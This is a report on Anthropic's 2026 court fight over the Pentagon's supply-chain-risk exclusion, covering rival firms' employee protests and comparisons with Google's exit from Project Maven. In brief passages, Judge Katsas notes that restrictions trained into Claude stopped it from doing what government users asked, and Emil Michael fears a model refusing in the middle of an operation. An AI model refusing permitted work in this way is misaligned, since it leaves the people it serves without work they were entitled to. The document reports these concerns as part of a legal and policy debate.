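Anthropic had less success in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

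The final decision came on 25 September, when Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had argued that a supply chain risk requires ill intent. Katsas disagreed, taking "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the ruling depended on what Anthropic did, not why. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

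Katsas also saw more danger in Claude itself than Lin had. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and Katsas wrote that these had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which Anthropic worked with the agency to fix. The agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, so the case is weak evidence of how the military's version would behave. Lin had also found that the two red lines existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. But Katsas's concern applies even without such means, because a model's training can affect its answers without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

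The courts disagreed most sharply over speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. He noted that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a contract in 2025, had kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and had acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Lin had concluded the opposite from much the same chronology, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years and then punished Anthropic the day after Amodei criticised its position in public. The timing cannot show whether the refusal or the publicity led to the exclusion, because Amodei refused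 the clause and publicised the refusal in a single statement. Michael's memo does not resolve the question either, since it gives both the contract terms and the hostile publicity as reasons.

Katsas thought the Pentagon had satisfied due process by notifying Anthropic promptly and letting it contest the exclusion afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received the notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

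Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the wording and history of the 2018 law that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that the law therefore did not cover Anthropic. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. She did not address the First Amendment because she decided the case on the statute.

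The statute's "any person" is broader than the "adversary" of § 3252, which supports the majority, but "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, which supports Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The appointing president's party does not fully explain the split. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted that President Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. However, George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson.

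### What is in force

The § 4713 exclusion stands, so the Pentagon may not buy Claude for the systems the exclusion covers, and contractors may not use Claude in their work on those systems. Lin's ruling applies to the other measures, so Trump's order does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude, and defence contractors may use it in business unrelated to the military. The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

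On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon declined to comment. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

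A victory there might not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. The department has "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from the Maven Smart System, the BBC reported on 5 October, and neither court has ordered it to buy them again. Other officials have kept working with the company. In April, Amodei and senior White House staff discussed Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos.

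## 2026: what rivals, their staff and commentators made of the comparison

### Do employees still have leverage?

Hundreds of employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it. They signed as individuals. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, called the brief an unusual show of solidarity between rivals.

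Despite the February letter, OpenAI agreed to make its models available to the Pentagon for "all lawful use" hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI maintained that the deal protected the same red lines, which Amodei called "safety theater". On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Staff pressure was not the only reason, since customers were boycotting ChatGPT at the same time.

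Elon Musk's xAI accepted similar terms, and then Google did. When news of Google's likely deal leaked in April, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. The signing became public on 27 April. By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, under a quarter of the number on the 2018 petition. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

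The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. It states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thinks the contract also requires Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents a lawful use. To Bullock, OpenAI's contract seemed to rule out some kinds of domestic surveillance, which would make Google's more permissive. But OpenAI has published less of its contract, and other clauses may weaken that restriction.

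Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thinks workers have less influence than they had in 2018. Technology companies have been cutting jobs and moving the money into AI, which they think may even replace engineers. Good pay had also kept staff from organising in earlier years, and Google has since closed many of the channels that the Maven protesters used. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one. The 2018 protesters could also point to a single project with a known purpose, whereas employees who work on Gemini cannot find out what the Pentagon does with it.

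Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, concluded early in 2026 that mass protest would not sway the company. He reasons in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Google could withstand losing 100 research engineers, but not a few people it would struggle to replace. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, and collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to him. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. Demis Hassabis referred the draft to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account never assessed it. Turner left after Google signed the contract.

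This is one participant's account. Turner chose not to disclose private conversations, so it does not show what Dean or Hassabis may have argued in them. Dean has since left too. Turner edited *Why I Left Google DeepMind* on 5 August to credit him with honouring his pledge, but has left open whether the contract was why Dean left.

The protests did have some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their worry that the company might back out again. Employees may therefore have delayed a contract, though they could not prevent it.

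Since May the opposition has continued mainly through resignations. A Google director quit over the Pentagon contracts in June and called the decision "unavoidable" (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Two DeepMind researchers followed in October. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them (王 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). The other, Sofia Liguori, who had worked on routing electricity through power grids, objected to Google's contracts with both Israel and the Pentagon. She told Biddle (2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*) that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Google told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract against its AI Principles and that its policies forbid retaliation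 against staff who raise concerns.

DeepMind's London employees are also trying to form a union. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles such disputes, to trigger a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts eligible staff at roughly 1,000. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200 and expects a vote soon. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. According to employees, its lawyers argue that a union could bargain over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. If the lawyers are right, the organisers could win the ballot and still have no formal say over the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

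The organisers believe they are in a strong position because researchers with their skills are scarce, and DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years. Even if Laura Nolan is right about most of Google's engineers, the organisers could be right about themselves. They can point to one result. After Liguori published an employment contract that barred staff from criticising DeepMind for life, the company began looking at amending such clauses, according to Steinhorn, whose article is openly sympathetic to the union. The Pentagon contract has not changed in the more than seven months since the April agreement, whereas in 2018 Google gave up Maven within three months of the first press report.

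### Was Anthropic's refusal a repeat of Google's exit?

Journalists were comparing Anthropic with Google before Hegseth had set his deadline. In January, The Observer's column *Guess who the US military just recruited Private AI* (2026) used Google as "the standard case study" of a high-minded company that slides into military work, and asked whether Anthropic had taken its first step in the same direction. A month later, Fortune's *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) used the same history to explain a company's resistance, calling the dispute "reminiscent of an uproar several years ago" over Maven.

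Jack Shanahan, the general who ran Maven when Google left, has said that he is more sympathetic to Anthropic than he was to Google, even though he had more reason than most to side with the Pentagon. He argued in a LinkedIn post, reprinted in Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, that no current language model belongs in a fully autonomous lethal weapon and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He also called Anthropic's limit on surveillance "a reasonable second redline", as quoted in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*.

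Shanahan seems to distinguish the two cases by the technology. Google's staff objected to software that he thought worked well and whose results a person would check, while Anthropic refused a use for which he considers the technology unfit. He therefore sides with Anthropic on autonomous weapons for now, but his argument would weaken as the models improve. Amodei's argument has the same weakness because it also rests on reliability.

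Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, was more worried about dependence. On a podcast in March, he said that after the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in it. Anthropic calls this a routine inquiry, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software went down, or "some refusal happened", in the next such fight. He took the problem to Hegseth, and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes him saying that the Pentagon's leaders saw they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

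The Pentagon did not have this problem with Google, which gave nine months' notice that it would leave, when Maven's software was still experimental. By January 2026 Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified settings. GZERO Media (2026) reports that language models let US forces process five times as many targets a day. A supplier in that position can do more harm by stopping suddenly than Google could have done by leaving. Michael did not show that Anthropic intended to stop.

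Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, thinks the comparison explains the Pentagon's anger but does not justify its conduct. In *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, published on the day of Hegseth's deadline, he argues that Google's exit convinced officials that Silicon Valley "would abandon the warfighter the moment it became politically inconvenient", and he considers that belief justified. But he says that Anthropic was not walking away, and that the Pentagon had accepted the company's two limits before changing its mind. In an ordinary contract, he writes, a customer whose requirements change ends the deal and does not coerce the supplier.

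Wildeford is right that Anthropic wanted to stay. Besides its existing work, the company applied to use language models in voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to GZERO Media, in a Pentagon competition with $100 million in prizes. But this does not fully answer the Pentagon's concerns. A company that stays on conditions may raise its objections again when the military is relying on its product. An official who worries mainly about interruption might reasonably prefer Google's decision to leave in 2018 to Anthropic's behaviour.

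Wildeford also claims that Google's exit did "real and lasting" damage, leaving analysts without the tools they had been promised and forcing programmes to start again. He names no programme, and the claim has limited support, since Google completed its contract and Maven kept growing afterwards. Most press reports say Palantir took over the work, while Beatrice Nolan names Amazon and Microsoft.

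The account of Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, fits both. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that Colonel Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, had wanted Google to build "a kind of Google Earth for war", in which an officer would click on a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinates and target it. When it became clear that Google would not renew its contract, Cukor called Palantir and pitched the idea that became the Maven Smart System. Amazon and Microsoft supplied algorithms. In 2022, when the software struggled to recognise tanks in the Ukrainian snow, American officers called both companies and asked for something better.

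Cukor therefore lost a planned product and some time when Google left. A few analysts may have waited longer for useful software, but they were not without tools for long. Manson's account also supports the 2018 protesters on one point. If Cukor already had a targeting map in mind for Google, the company's assurances about "non-offensive uses" covered only part of what its customer wanted.

Officials' distrust of Google lasted anyway, as their hesitation in March 2026 shows. On that half of the argument Wildeford has good evidence.

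Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, was working for General Dunford at the Pentagon when Google left Project Maven. He is struck by how far the companies' limits have moved. Google at first did not want to support the taking of life directly. Anthropic accepts that but objects to doing it with fully autonomous weapons. Bateman thinks this suggests the government is gradually winning the argument, although nobody has settled where its authority over the technology ends and a company's begins.

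The remaining gap over weapons may have been smaller than either side's public statements implied. Manson says the talks came down partly to the word "appropriate". Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which she reads as allowing a person to supervise a weapon without making each decision. Anthropic could not be sure that such wording ruled out what it opposed. In April Google accepted a clause that depends on the same word, and lawyers doubt that it binds the Pentagon.

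### What other suppliers learned

Wildeford expected the Pentagon's threats to drive companies away. He thought a supplier that saw the Pentagon accept terms, reopen them and then punish Anthropic for holding to them would decide to stay off classified networks. "Do what Google did with Maven and walk away," he wrote. But OpenAI signed with the Pentagon that same day, and xAI and Google followed. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies that had agreed to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Besides Google, 王 lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection.

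So far the prediction has failed, and Reflection's agreement makes it hard to argue that only giants with government business to protect were willing to sign. But the companies that signed did not necessarily approve of the Pentagon's conduct. Microsoft signed an agreement and also filed a brief in Anthropic's case, according to Turner. The threats may still have influenced the companies. In March Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the designation stood, the government could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Beatrice Nolan reports that Google could now justify its contract by pointing to the legal and business risks of refusing. Wildeford seems to have been right that companies would respond to the punishment, but wrong about how. They avoided the same punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms, although the prospect of new business gave them a reason to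 do that anyway.

Wildeford himself clearly states the case for those terms. Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, and Lockheed Martin does not choose the missions for its aircraft. If every contractor could veto certain uses on moral grounds, he writes, company boards would end up shaping military doctrine. Altman made a related point after OpenAI's deal, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He did not name Anthropic, but the remark followed Amodei's accusation that Altman had offered Trump "dictator-style praise".

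The comparison with missiles is limited because a manufacturer tests a missile for a known purpose and can say what it will do, while language models, as Wildeford points out, are harder to certify. He therefore thinks a supplier's warning about reliability should be considered. His objection about vetoes applies more strongly to the surveillance limit, because that limit rests on a judgment about what the law ought to forbid.

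Michael's answer to dependence was to hire more suppliers. "I want all of them," he said on the podcast, and on "the same exact terms", because "I need redundancy". Agreements with eight companies solve much of the problem he described to Hegseth, though the Pentagon would still need time to replace one model with another in a system. They also weaken the case for treating Anthropic's limits as a danger, because the military loses little if Claude refuses a task that another company's model will do. Identical terms matter most if several suppliers might adopt the same red lines, as the Google and OpenAI employees had urged in February. Turner thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused together, and that Google could have helped bring this about by showing independence earlier.

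Bateman worries more about a supplier that never objects. He thinks the Pentagon usually gets its way with reluctant contractors but has a worse record with contractors it cannot do without, which can raise prices or stop improving their products. He sees Palantir, which now runs the system that almost every US command uses, as more likely to cause that kind of trouble. Palantir owes part of its position to Google's exit, so the lasting effect of the 2018 withdrawal on the Pentagon may be dependence on the company that replaced Google.

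The anonymous DeepMind researcher has a different long-term fear: if companies get used to handing over general-purpose models with few enforceable limits, they will find it much harder to tighten the terms once the models can do more. The contracts make little immediate difference to autonomous weapons, because today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone.

According to GZERO Media, Manson sees the dispute as partly a performance on all sides, although it exposed a real tension over guardrails. In The American Conservative, Jack Poulson, a scientist who left Google over a censored search engine for China, called Anthropic's stand "on brand" for a company that distinguishes itself from OpenAI by its ethics. He suggested that the stand let employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles". Claude reportedly overtook ChatGPT in app downloads in March.

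There is some truth in the view that the dispute was a performance. Trump's post about a "woke" company was plainly meant for an audience, and Anthropic gained customers from its refusal. But companies do not usually risk billions of dollars of revenue for a performance, and Anthropic could not have known in February that the courts would block part of the punishment. The terms that Michael thought were "very close" on 4 March suggest that both sides had exaggerated their differences, but not that they had invented them.

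Wildeford and Shanahan both want to take the question out of contract negotiations. Wildeford asks Congress to set reliability standards for military AI, require reports of failures, oversee autonomous weapons and limit domestic AI surveillance. Shanahan wants government, industry and universities to work together on rules for every company's models. Such rules would give the Pentagon the uniform terms that Michael wants. They would also address Anthropic's complaint that the law has not caught up with what AI can do, although a company might still find them too weak and refuse to sign a contract.
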